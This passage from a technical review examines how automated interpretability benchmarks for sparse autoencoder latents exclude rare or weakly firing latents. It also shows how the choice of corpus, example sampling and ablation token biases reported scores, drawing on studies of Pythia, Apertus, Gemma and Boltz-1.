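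Another convention is to draw the explainer's examples from across a latent's range of activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues credit this to Anthropic's 2023 dictionary paper. Their scoring test uses ten passages from each tenth of that range, so in effect a latent needs at least 100 activating passages to be scored. *Resurrecting the Salmon* also samples by strength, with 40 examples for the explainer and 50 for the test.

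*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relaxes the requirement in its study of a protein model. It runs six trials for each tenth of the range that contains any examples, so each latent gets between 24 and 54 trials. Latents with gaps in their range stay in the study but get less precise scores.

The Boltz-1 study is also unusual in reporting both its selection rule and its counts. The researchers sampled 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, and 141 of them (94%) passed a further screen on how densely they fire. That band contains only 40% of latents, so the results describe at most 38% of the dictionary. The researchers chose the band after an earlier comparison of more frequently firing latents found almost none that were clearly interpretable, so they had some knowledge of the scores when they set the rule.

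### The coverage counts of van der Ben and colleagues

Van der Ben and colleagues studied two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. Their main SAEs have 16,384 latents for Pythia and 65,536 for Apertus, both with an L0 of 160. They ran five experiments, each varying one part of the evaluation:

- the evaluation corpus (four options)
- the random draw of activating examples (five draws)
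- the language model that writes the explanation (two models)
- the wording of the explanation (three paraphrases)
- the SAE's design (three designs)

The evaluation scored explanations by detection, fuzzing, simulation and purity. Simulation tests whether a judge can predict how strongly a latent fires, and purity tests whether strong firings are specific to the described concept. Changes to the evaluation affected the scores more than changes to the SAE's design did.

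The four corpora were the Pile (on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. Each contributed 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. To find about 250 active latents per experiment, the researchers drew 300 latents at random for Pythia and 2,000 for Apertus. A latent counted as active if its highest activation anywhere in the corpus exceeded 0.1 on Pythia or 100 on Apertus, where activations are much larger. The researchers then gave the explainer each active latent's ten strongest sequences, or fewer if it did not have ten.

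The table gives the number of latents with at least one activating example, and the number with ten.

| Model and requirement | Latents drawn | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code | All four corpora | Any corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, one example | 300 | 258 | 236 | 215 | 223 | 190 | 258 |
| Pythia-160M, ten examples | 300 | 143 | 134 | 131 | 133 | 121 | 143 |
| Apertus-8B, one example | 2,000 | 244 | 244 | 234 | 221 | 189 | 264 |
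| Apertus-8B, ten examples | 2,000 | 130 | 130 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 130 |

On the Pile, 86% of Pythia latents are evaluated if a latent needs one example, and 48% if it needs ten. For Apertus, the shares are 12% and 6.5%. Van der Ben and colleagues write that requiring ten examples reduces the number of Apertus latents by 51%, which matches the drop from 264 to 130. Relative to the 2,000 latents they sampled, the reduction is 93.5%.

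The paper attributes the low Apertus figures to sparse firing. With an L0 of 160 and 65,536 latents, the average latent fires on 0.24% of tokens, which is less than once per 32-token sequence. But the corpus has 10,000 sequences, so a latent firing at that rate would fire about 780 times. Average sparsity therefore cannot explain why 88% of the latents failed. Either most of them fire far less often than average, and perhaps never, or they fire without ever reaching an activation of 100. The counts do not show which. The comparison with Pythia also suggests another factor, since the average Pythia latent fires four times as often but is seven times as likely to pass.

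One possible explanation is that the activation threshold is stricter for Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues describe activations in single digits for Pythia and in the hundreds to thousands for Apertus. A threshold of 0.1 is 2% of the peak for a latent that peaks at 5, while a threshold of 100 is 20% of the peak for one that peaks at 500. A latent that peaks at 90 would never reach the threshold of 100.

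### How small is the selection bias?

Van der Ben and colleagues say that the choice of corpus introduces "a small selection bias", because it determines which latents they can score. The counts for Apertus mostly support the claim that the bias is small. The number of active latents ranges from 221 to 244 across the four corpora, and the number with ten examples varies by two. The choice matters more for Pythia, where 43 fewer latents are active on Wikipedia than on the Pile, a difference equal to 14% of the latents drawn.

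The description fits less well for estimating a mean over the whole dictionary, because the error grows with the share of latents left out. If the unscored latents would have averaged 0.05 lower on detection than the scored ones, requiring one example on the Pile would inflate the Pythia mean by only 0.007, but requiring ten would inflate it by 0.026. For Apertus, the errors would be 0.044 and 0.047. By comparison, the mean detection score on Pythia varied by 0.033 across the four corpora.

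These figures assume that every unscored latent could have been scored, which overstates the bias if many are permanently dead. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 Apertus latents can never fire. The 244 active ones are then 49% of the remaining 500, and the same 0.05 difference produces an error of 0.026 instead of 0.044. The size of the bias therefore depends on how many latents are dead and on how the other unscored latents would have scored.

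The experiment on corpora also excludes any latent that was not active in all four corpora, such as one that fires on code but never on Wikipedia. This leaves 190 of the 258 Pythia latents that were active in at least one corpus, and 189 of the 264 for Apertus. The experiment measures how much scores depend on the corpus, but it excludes the latents whose behaviour depends on the corpus most.

The other experiments cover different shares of the latents. For Apertus, the comparison of explanations covers 256 latents when the researchers vary the explainer but only 159 when they vary the draw of examples. Each draw takes ten sequences from the 100 that activate the latent most strongly, and a latent that seldom fires may not have that many.

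### Exclusions by design and by accident

The next table sets the rules side by side. The last column assumes that the evaluator has kept a record of each latent's activations.

| Study | Latents considered | Selection rule | Evaluation corpus | Evaluated share | Share reported? | Scores likely missing at random given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Dictionaries of up to 16 million latents | Fires at least once | 10 million tokens | 93% in the largest dictionary | Yes, as a dead share | Firing count |
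| Paulo and colleagues, output experiments | 131,000-latent dictionaries | Fires on at least 200 tokens | 10 million tokens | About 70% | Yes, as an average over layers | Firing count |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Dictionaries of 4,000 to 1 million latents | Not dead; 1,000 sampled | 2 million tokens | Unknown | Not in the published settings | Firing count |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | SAEs for medical text | At least 250 examples; at most 1,000 latents | 49 million tokens | Unknown | Not with the rule | Firing count |
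| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | One layer of a protein model | Middle band of frequency, then a density screen | Not stated with the rule | At most 38% | In part: 141 of 150 sampled | Frequency and density |
| *Beyond a Bag of Features* | Three groups of latents | Has activations beyond its strongest examples | Not stated with the rule | Unknown | Not with the rule | Full activation record |
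| van der Ben and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 300 from a 16,384-latent dictionary | Peak activation above 0.1 | 320,000 tokens | 86%, or 48% with ten examples | Yes, as counts | Peak activation |
| van der Ben and colleagues, Apertus-8B | 2,000 from a 65,536-latent dictionary | Peak activation above 100 | 320,000 tokens | 12%, or 6.5% with ten examples | Yes, as counts | Peak activation |

All of these rules depend on how a latent fires, so the scores are missing at random for an evaluator who has the firing records, but may not be for a reader who sees only the average score. The hard cutoffs still violate positivity, because the latents they exclude have no chance of being scored.

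Evaluators exclude some latents deliberately by setting minimum example counts or frequency bands, and they can list the latents that fail. Other exclusions depend on the text they happen to use. When Paulo and colleagues switched from their general corpus to the Pile, the share of latents with fewer than 200 firings fell from 30% to 15%, so a 200-firing minimum would exclude half as many latents on the Pile.

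Passage length also affects which latents fire. The 15% of latents that never fired on the general corpus were tested on contexts of only 256 tokens. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, only 5% never fired, so two-thirds of the apparently dead latents had lacked enough preceding text. SAEBench uses contexts of 128 tokens and van der Ben and colleagues use 32, so both may be excluding latents for the same reason, even where the corpus matches the training data.

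Activation thresholds are deliberate, but their effect depends on the units. A fixed threshold such as 100 removes every latent whose activations are on a smaller scale. SAEBench avoids this with a relative threshold. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, a window counts as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its own highest activation. Any latent that fires at all passes that test at its peak.

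Some evaluations exclude latents as a side effect of a sensible decision to ignore certain tokens. Karvonen and colleagues ignore activations on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them. Paulo and colleagues discard activations on the start token for the same reason. A latent that fires only on the ignored tokens then looks dead.

Leaving out latents with failed explanations could distort results the most, because failure is directly related to the score. Van der Ben and colleagues prompt the explainer to say so if the pattern is unclear. The judge can then still test the latent's explanation, which probably gets a low score instead of disappearing from the average. Paulo and colleagues note that cheap scoring makes it easy to filter out bad explanations. This helps someone building a catalogue of reliable explanations, but an average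 taken after filtering would mostly reflect how strict the filter was.

Suppose 100 latents meet a paper's stated firing rule. The explanations for 80 of them score 0.85 on average, and those for the other 20 would average 0.55, so the average over all 100 is 0.79. If the software drops 10 of the 20 low-scoring latents, the average rises to 0.82, and readers can't tell from the firing rule that any were dropped.

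### What a paper would need to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for papers that use automated scores. It covers the corpus, how the evaluator samples examples, the number of independent draws, the explainer model and at least one measure of stability. The checklist omits the share of latents evaluated, although their own coverage table shows how to report it.

1. The number of latents in the dictionary, how many the evaluator drew, and whether the draw was random.
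2. The number that remained after each filter, in the order the evaluator applied them, with dead latents counted separately from those that fired but fell short of a minimum.
3. The conditions behind those counts: the number of tokens, the source of the text, the context length, any tokens ignored, and the activation threshold.
4. The number of latents dropped later because an explanation or a judgment failed.
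5. The number of replacements, if the evaluator kept drawing until the sample reached a target size.

Replacing latents that go unscored hides how many were dropped. An evaluator who tries 125 latents to get 100 scores has scored 80% of them, while one who tries 1,000 has scored only 10%. Both would report a mean over 100 latents.

A random sample of a few hundred or a few thousand latents is enough to estimate what share of the whole dictionary would pass. In the Apertus case, 244 of 2,000 latents (12.2%) passed on the Pile, with a 95% margin of about 1.4 percentage points. This implies that between 7,000 and 9,000 of the 65,536 latents would pass the same test on the same corpus. SAEBench could publish an exact figure, since it has to identify which latents are not dead before sampling from them.

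Counts alone show what share of latents was evaluated. To tell which way the results are biased, readers also need to know how the excluded latents differ from the rest. Evaluators could publish a file with one row per latent, listing its firing count, its peak activation and the filter that removed it, if any. The file would have only 65,536 rows for the Apertus dictionary, and evaluators already compute most of this data when they run the SAE over the corpus.

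## Are rare latents easier or harder to interpret than common ones?

Among latents with enough examples to score, the most frequent ones tend to be the hardest to interpret. If that trend continued below the usual frequency cutoffs, benchmarks that leave out rare latents would understate the average quality of the dictionaries they test. But few studies have measured the relation directly, their findings conflict, and some removed the rarest latents before measuring it.

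### Google DeepMind's frequency-weighted scores

The most direct evidence comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They then gave a language model an explanation of a latent, had it estimate how strongly the latent would fire in new passages, and scored the estimates by their rank correlation with the true strengths. At every sparsity level, scores fell as firing frequency rose.

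They argue that the usual average, which counts every latent equally, hides this problem. In their extreme case, most latents in a dictionary each detect one pair of adjacent tokens, while a few others reconstruct everything else. Suppose 9,000 latents detect pairs, score 0.95 and each fire once in 100,000 tokens. Another 1,000 score 0.10 and each fire on half of all tokens. The mean over latents is 0.865, but the mean over firings is 0.10, because nearly every firing comes from the second group.

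The gap between the two averages has the same form as the selection error. If $f$ is a latent's firing frequency and $\bar{f}$ is the mean frequency in the dictionary, then

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{firing}} - \bar{Y} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, Y)}{\bar{f}}$$

When frequent latents score lower, the covariance is negative and the mean over firings is below the mean over latents.

Smith and colleagues used both averages to compare three SAE designs, JumpReLU, TopK and Gated, which use different rules for which latents fire. They also tested a modified JumpReLU. The standard version penalises only the average firing frequency, so a few latents can fire constantly if the others fire rarely enough to compensate. The modified version also penalises squared frequency, which removed most of the very frequent latents.

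With latents weighted equally, the scores showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK scored slightly higher than the JumpReLU versions at a given sparsity. With latents weighted by frequency, nearly all the designs scored lower as L0 rose, but the modified JumpReLU improved again at high L0. It also tended to beat the standard JumpReLU, though Gated scored best at low L0. The choice of weights therefore affects which design looks better, and Smith and colleagues recommend plotting both averages.

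The team's earlier work sampled latents uniformly and excluded those that fired too rarely to provide enough data. Frequency weighting makes that cutoff almost irrelevant, but the weighted score contains almost no information about rare latents.

### What dense latents do

A frequent latent may still be meaningful even if it scores low. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of one SAE's dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents formed as before. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations, not an accident of training.

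Some of these latents track a token's position in a sentence, paragraph or text. Others mark content words, promote next tokens that start with a particular letter, or regulate the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. One class seems to track the main topic of the current text. For example, a latent might separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and separate different subjects in another.

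To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along these latents' directions and asked a language model judge which subject the resulting text matched. For the 11 pairs of latents that responded best, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples it compared against came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Automated scoring relies on one fixed explanation per latent, so it would probably give these latents low scores even though they carry specific information.

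Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Their counts imply about 100 dense latents at the layer where they looked for letter-related ones. These are a tiny part of a dictionary with thousands of latents, but if L0 is 50, then 100 latents that each fire on 10% of tokens account for a fifth of all firings.

Whether a latent is dense also depends on the corpus. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in text in a single language. A latent specific to French could be dense on French text and nearly dead on English text, so any measured relation between frequency and interpretability applies to the corpus it was measured on.

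### How matching on frequency hid a difference

Researchers comparing two kinds of latents often match them on firing frequency, so that frequency cannot explain any difference. This matching can hide a real difference if few latents in the matched frequency range are interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random start are easier to interpret. It found no difference between the most and least reproducible latents after matching on frequency, but the matching had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable.

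They then sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. A latent passed if the judge picked out the odd passage at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Nine of the 17 reproducible latents passed (53%), but only eight of the other 124 did (6.5%).

A second analysis, which used labelled biological categories instead of a judge, covered 12,204 latents across 21 layers. Selecting reproducible latents multiplied the proportion that matched a category by 1.97 between the 20th and 60th percentiles and by 1.88 below the 20th. It made almost no difference above the 60th percentile. Calculating the percentiles separately for each layer extended the effect to the 80th percentile.

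Matching can estimate a difference only at frequencies where the two groups overlap. Here they overlapped only in a band where nearly every latent failed, so matching could not have detected even a large difference elsewhere.

The study supports the view that frequent latents are harder to interpret, but its latents are active unusually often. Its SAE keeps 256 of 2,048 latents active on each amino acid, so the average latent is active on 12.5% of amino acids, which would count as dense in a language model. Its high-frequency results may therefore be better evidence about dense latents than about the difference between rare and ordinary ones.

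### Are rare latents specific, or are they noise?

A latent that responds only to a narrow pattern can be easy to name. One Boltz-1 latent fires on the amino acid histidine in a three-part motif that occurs 23 times in the corpus of 196,175 amino acids. It detected nine of those occurrences and passed the test. It was among the less reproducible latents, so a rule that kept only reproducible latents would have dropped it.

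Some evidence from language models supports this explanation. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares a new SAE design with TopK on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 16,384 latents. The new design's latents fired less often, responded to a narrower range of tokens and scored higher. However, the designs also compute activations differently, so the lower frequency may not be the cause of the higher scores.

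A latent can also be too specific to be useful. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) points out that a large enough SAE could learn a separate latent for every activation in its training data. It would reconstruct those activations very well, but its latents would reveal nothing general about the model.

Rare latents may instead be noise, which would make their scores low. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher scores on average, although many that appeared in only one also scored well. This supports the noise explanation only if rare latents are less likely to appear in multiple SAEs, but the comparison does not break the results down by frequency.

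SAEs trained for rare concepts give less encouraging results. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained a general SAE further on physics text. Its latents then covered more of the rare physics tokens, but their explanations predicted firings no better than those from an SAE trained further on general web text. When the researchers changed the loss to emphasise the worst-reconstructed examples, the latents fired more broadly and their explanations improved. They attribute the improvement to broader latents being easier to explain, the opposite of the DeepMind trend. However, they tested each explanation on just ten passages, and the change in loss could have improved the latents in other ways.

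Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how often a latent fires and a different measure of quality, which they call sensitivity. To measure it, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent.

That figure describes only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled latents. The others were excluded because they fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens or failed to fire on enough of their own examples after shortening. If sensitivity drops sharply among very rare latents, a correlation calculated after this filter would not show the drop. Sensitivity also correlates only weakly with interpretability (0.24). 82 of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of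 the new passages.

Even a reliable trend would be of little help in predicting how interpretable an individual latent is. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests how well a text's embedding, a list of numbers summarising its meaning, predicts whether a latent fires on it. The paper groups the results by frequency because rare latents provide fewer examples to learn from. Predictability varies within every frequency group, though the test excludes latents with fewer than ten activations in the test data.

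### A causal comparison that changes sign

Whether rare latents matter to the model is a separate question from whether anyone can explain them. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) switched off individual latents and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. He compared 40 latents from the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary with 35 latents of matching frequency from an untrained dictionary with random directions.

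The trained rare latents typically had 0.683 times the effect of random directions (95% interval 0.459 to 0.961), so by this measure they matter less. Noël then divided each effect by how much switching off the latent changed the activations. For the same latents, the ratio became 1.687 (interval 1.171 to 2.498), so rare latents now appeared to matter more than random directions.

The conclusion reversed because the interventions on random latents were larger, roughly 2.5 times larger judging from the two ratios. Intervention size also varies with latent frequency, with a median of 3.60 in the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 in the most frequent tenth. A raw comparison of rare and common latents therefore compares small interventions with large ones. Once Noël accounted for size, frequency did not predict causal effect in either dictionary.

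The raw effect measures how much a latent contributes at its actual firing strength, while the adjusted effect measures how influential its direction is per unit of change. Both groups are small, and Noël warns that any result from a single corpus is provisional. The effect also depends on which token the researcher measures.

If rare latents also fire weakly in other dictionaries, a fixed activation threshold like the one van der Ben and colleagues used could affect interpretability benchmarks by excluding some latents that fire often enough to score.

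### What too few examples do to a score

A benchmark could include rare latents by accepting fewer examples per latent, but each score would then be noisier. With SAEBench's 14 test passages, the score for a latent with a true accuracy of 0.85 already has a standard error of 0.095. Only four of those passages are chosen because the latent fires in them, so the estimate of how often the judge recognises a firing is even less precise. If the judge recognises 75% of firings, the standard error of that estimate is 0.22.

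This noise largely cancels in a mean, but not in a count of latents that pass a threshold. In the Boltz-1 study, each latent received between 24 and 54 trials. A latent with a true accuracy of 0.4 should fail, but it would pass by chance 21% of the time with 24 trials and about 9% of the time with 54. If most latents have a true accuracy below the threshold, fewer trials inflate the number that pass.

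Giving the explainer too few examples can also shift a score's expected value, because the explanation may miss some contexts in which the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires equally often in four kinds of text: recipes, contracts, news and computer code. Three random examples will cover, on average, 58% of these kinds ($1 - 0.75^3$), while 40 will almost certainly cover all four.

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of the passages where the latent fires in kinds of text that the explanation mentions, 10% of those where it fires in other kinds, and 95% of those where it is inactive. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the same latent has an expected score of 0.93 if its explanation is based on 40 examples and 0.76 if it is based on three.

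A shortage of passages where a latent fires can also raise its expected score. Paulo and Belrose found that judges were up to 20 percentage points more accurate on a latent's strongest firings than on its weakest. If the judge in SAEBench's test is right on 90% of the two strong firings, 70% of the two weaker ones and 95% of the ten random passages, the expected score is 0.91. If the latent has no weaker firings in the corpus and the evaluator leaves those two passages out, the expected score rises to 0.94.

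Scores for rare and common latents are comparable only if both come from the same number and mix of examples. An evaluator could score common latents with all their examples, then score them again with only as many as a rare latent would have. The difference would show how much of any gap between rare and common latents comes from the number of examples.

### Which way the bias runs

The direction of the bias depends on what the score is meant to estimate. In a hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 latents, 6,900 each fire on 0.5% of tokens and score 0.80, and 100 dense latents each fire on 20% of tokens and score 0.60. The other 3,000 each fire once in 200,000 tokens, so the benchmark excludes them and reports a mean of 0.80 over the 7,000 it scored.

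The table shows how far this figure is from each of three possible estimands, assuming first that the rare latents would average 0.90 because they are specific, and then that they would average 0.55 because many are noise.

| What the reader wants to know | True value if rare latents score 0.90 | Error in the reported 0.80 | True value if rare latents score 0.55 | Error in the reported 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
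| Mean over all latents | 0.83 | −0.03 | 0.72 | +0.07 |
| Mean over firings | 0.73 | +0.07 | 0.73 | +0.07 |
| Mean over rare latents only | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.55 | +0.25 |

In both cases, the reported figure is higher than the mean over firings. Rare latents make up less than 0.1% of firings, so their scores barely affect that mean. The error comes from giving dense latents the same weight as the rest, and the DeepMind trend suggests that real benchmarks have an error in the same direction.

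It is unknown whether excluding latents below the cutoff makes the reported mean too high or too low. If the DeepMind trend continued below the cutoff, the reported mean would be too low. But latents just above the cutoff may be a poor guide to those far below it, where noise could be more common. The uncertainty is greatest for an auditor who cares specifically about rare latents, because the benchmark has not scored any of them.

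## How much depends on where in the text a latent is measured?

Even when a latent has plenty of examples, evaluators score only a small part of its activity, usually the passages where it fires most strongly. This selection biases the latent's score if strong firings differ from weak ones, just as dropping whole latents biases a dictionary's average.

### Top examples in BERT

A well-known warning about top examples predates language-model SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model, and looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. One neuron seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with a date and described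 a historical event, and those from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of neurons' sets of top-ten examples, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns about as often (82%), so a clear theme in the top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

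Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's embedding space. Similar sentences are close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences, and each dataset occupies a different region. Top examples also tend to be unusual. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted without them.

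Some meanings did hold across datasets. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four, still far more than chance would produce. Top examples from one dataset can't show which patterns hold across datasets.

Top examples may represent an SAE latent better than a BERT neuron, because a latent is inactive on most text while a neuron has a value on every sentence. But the explanation of a latent can still depend on the corpus. When van der Ben and colleagues had a model explain one Apertus-8B latent on four corpora, the model's explanations were titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub code.

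### Weak firings and missed firings

SAEBench includes some weaker firings but still favours strong ones. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, SAEBench draws even its weaker examples with probability proportional to activation, so a firing twice as strong is twice as likely to appear.

Human readers, like language-model judges, do better on strong firings. When Paulo and Belrose took their own five-passage odd-one-out test, they were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest firings. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even on weak firings, but it fell more sharply for the others. A test that uses only strong firings therefore understates the difference between the most interpretable latents and the rest.

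In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different range of strengths. When four passages had some of the strongest firings and one had a very weak firing, Llama 3.1 70B, the language model acting as judge, picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With four weak firings and one strong one, it did no better than guessing. One reading is that strong firings share a property that many weak ones lack, while weak firings have less in common with one another.

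Where a latent is measured can affect comparisons between methods. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with transcoders, which are similar networks trained to predict a model component's output from its input. Explanations for both became less accurate at lower activation strengths, but accuracy fell faster for SAEs. Testing only the strongest activations would therefore have understated the transcoders' advantage.

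To see what such a test misses, suppose an explainer describes a latent as detecting questions about a song's meaning, and the latent fires in 1,000 of a million passages.

| Passages | Number | Number that fit the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest tenth of firings | 100 | 95 |
| Weaker firings | 900 | 480 |
| Latent silent | 999,000 | 575 |

If the latent is used as a detector of such questions, its precision, the share of its firings that fit the description, is 95% on the strongest firings but only 57.5% across all of them. Its recall is 50%, because it fires in 575 of the 1,150 passages that fit.

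Suppose a judge follows the explanation exactly, and the test has equal numbers of active and silent passages. The latent scores 0.97 if the active passages are its strongest firings, and 0.79 if they are a random sample of all its firings. Sampling from all firings therefore corrects the precision, but it doesn't reveal cases where the latent stays silent on text that fits the explanation, because ten random silent passages have only a 0.6% chance of including one.

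Gao and colleagues describe a real case, a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" earns a high score even though the latent ignores most uses of the word. (They call this poor precision, because they grade the explanation as a predictor of the latent, which swaps the two terms.)

Finding cases where a latent should fire but doesn't requires text chosen because it fits the explanation or resembles known examples, whether or not the latent fires on it. Tian and colleagues had a language model write such text and found eight latents with interpretability scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the new passages. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the passages began with the words meant to trigger them. Interpretability scores can also be too low. Most latents that scored low but fired on at least 80% of the new passages looked interpretable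 on inspection.

Another approach is to choose the word in advance. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) pairs sentences that contain the same word and labels whether its meaning is the same in both. For example, the "space" between someone's teeth has a different meaning from the outer "space" of astronauts, but the same meaning as an open "space" in the jungle. The test reports precision, recall and F1, so it can penalise an SAE both for merging different senses and for splitting a single one. The researcher, rather than the SAE's dictionary, determines where to measure, but the results cover only the chosen words.

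Researchers still have reasons to use top examples. Paulo and colleagues note that researchers adopted the mix of top and random passages to reduce noise without making many predictions, when each one was expensive. They also found that wider sampling has drawbacks. Explanations based on random firings cover more contexts but sometimes fit the strongest firings less well, and examples spread evenly across activation strengths can lead to descriptions too broad to be meaningful.

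### Noël's ablation experiment

Explanation tests use several passages per latent, but tests of a latent's effect on the model often use a single token. In single-latent ablation, the researcher removes the latent's contribution at token $t$ and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change:

$$h'_t = h_t - a_t d, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h'_t)\right)$$

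Here $h_t$ is the model's activation vector, $a_t$ is the latent's activation and $d$ is the latent's direction. The KL divergence is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they change.

Researchers usually ablate a latent at the token where it activates most strongly. Noël points out that this token depends on the dictionary, so researchers comparing two dictionaries may measure the same latent at two different tokens. He found the choice of token stated in only one of the five published ablation studies he checked.

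To find out how much this matters, he needed several dictionaries whose latents correspond one to one. SAEs trained from different random starts learn largely different latents, so he trained six TopK SAEs from the same start on 12 million tokens each. One was a standard version. Two kept their latents' directions close to the starting values, one more tightly than the other. Of the other three, one used a tenth of the learning rate, one used half as many active latents per token, and one used the same text in a different order. He did this for two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, and took 240 latents that were active in all six dictionaries.

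On an evaluation corpus of 384 sequences, any two of the six dictionaries gave the same token for only 13.9% of latents on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B. Picking at random among the tokens where each latent fires would produce a match for 3.5% of latents on Gemma-2-2B, about a quarter of the observed rate.

Noël then measured the effects under two designs. In the first, which follows usual practice, he measured each dictionary at its own strongest tokens, up to six per latent. In the second, he measured all six dictionaries at the same tokens. He chose these by ranking candidates on the lowest of the six activations, so that every dictionary fired at every token.

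He split the variation in measured effects into components. The important one here is the latent-by-dictionary share, which is large when a latent matters a lot in one dictionary and little in another. He also calculated a reliability coefficient, the expected squared correlation between results from one set of $n$ dictionaries and results from another:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{v_{\text{latent}}}{v_{\text{latent}} + v_{\text{latent} \times \text{dictionary}} + v_{\text{residual}}/n}$$

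| Model | Latents compared | Tokens used | Latent-by-dictionary share of variance | Reliability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | Each dictionary's own | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | Shared | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | Each dictionary's own | 11.9% | 0.634 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | Shared | 2.4% | 0.767 |

Most of the apparent difference between dictionaries in which latents matter came from measuring at different tokens. The 0.0% estimate means the value was too small to detect, because the method sets negative estimates to zero. The rise in the coefficient is not separate evidence, because the coefficient's denominator includes the latent-by-dictionary variance.

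These SAEs were trained on far less text than released ones, but the chosen token also differs between released dictionaries. Noël took six Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer and matched latents with similar directions. Across the 15 pairs of dictionaries, the chosen token was the same for 30% to 48% of matched latents. Even for latents with nearly identical directions, agreement reached only 60.2%. He could not test whether sharing tokens removes the disagreement in these dictionaries, because the test requires SAEs with a common starting point and no released set has one.

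A larger evaluation corpus makes the problem worse. As the corpus grew from 96 to 384 to 1,536 sequences, agreement between his own six dictionaries fell from 18.1% to 13.9% to 10.0% on Gemma-2-2B, and from 13.6% to 11.3% to 9.4% on Gemma-3-1B. Each added sequence brings more tokens that could be the one that activates a latent most strongly, so agreement falls even though more text usually makes a measurement more stable.

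### What the experiment's own filter removed

The shared-token design also excludes latents, because it can use a latent only if all six dictionaries fire on it at a common token. This was true of 55% of the sampled latents on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B. The variance comparison also required six usable tokens per dictionary, which left 93 of the 240 latents (39%) on Gemma-2-2B and 53 of 240 (22%) on Gemma-3-1B.

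Noël applied this filter to both designs, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them, but it does affect the size of the numbers. When each dictionary used its own tokens, the latent-by-dictionary share over the full sample was 18.4% on Gemma-2-2B and 24.8% on Gemma-3-1B, more than twice the shares for the latents that passed the filter.

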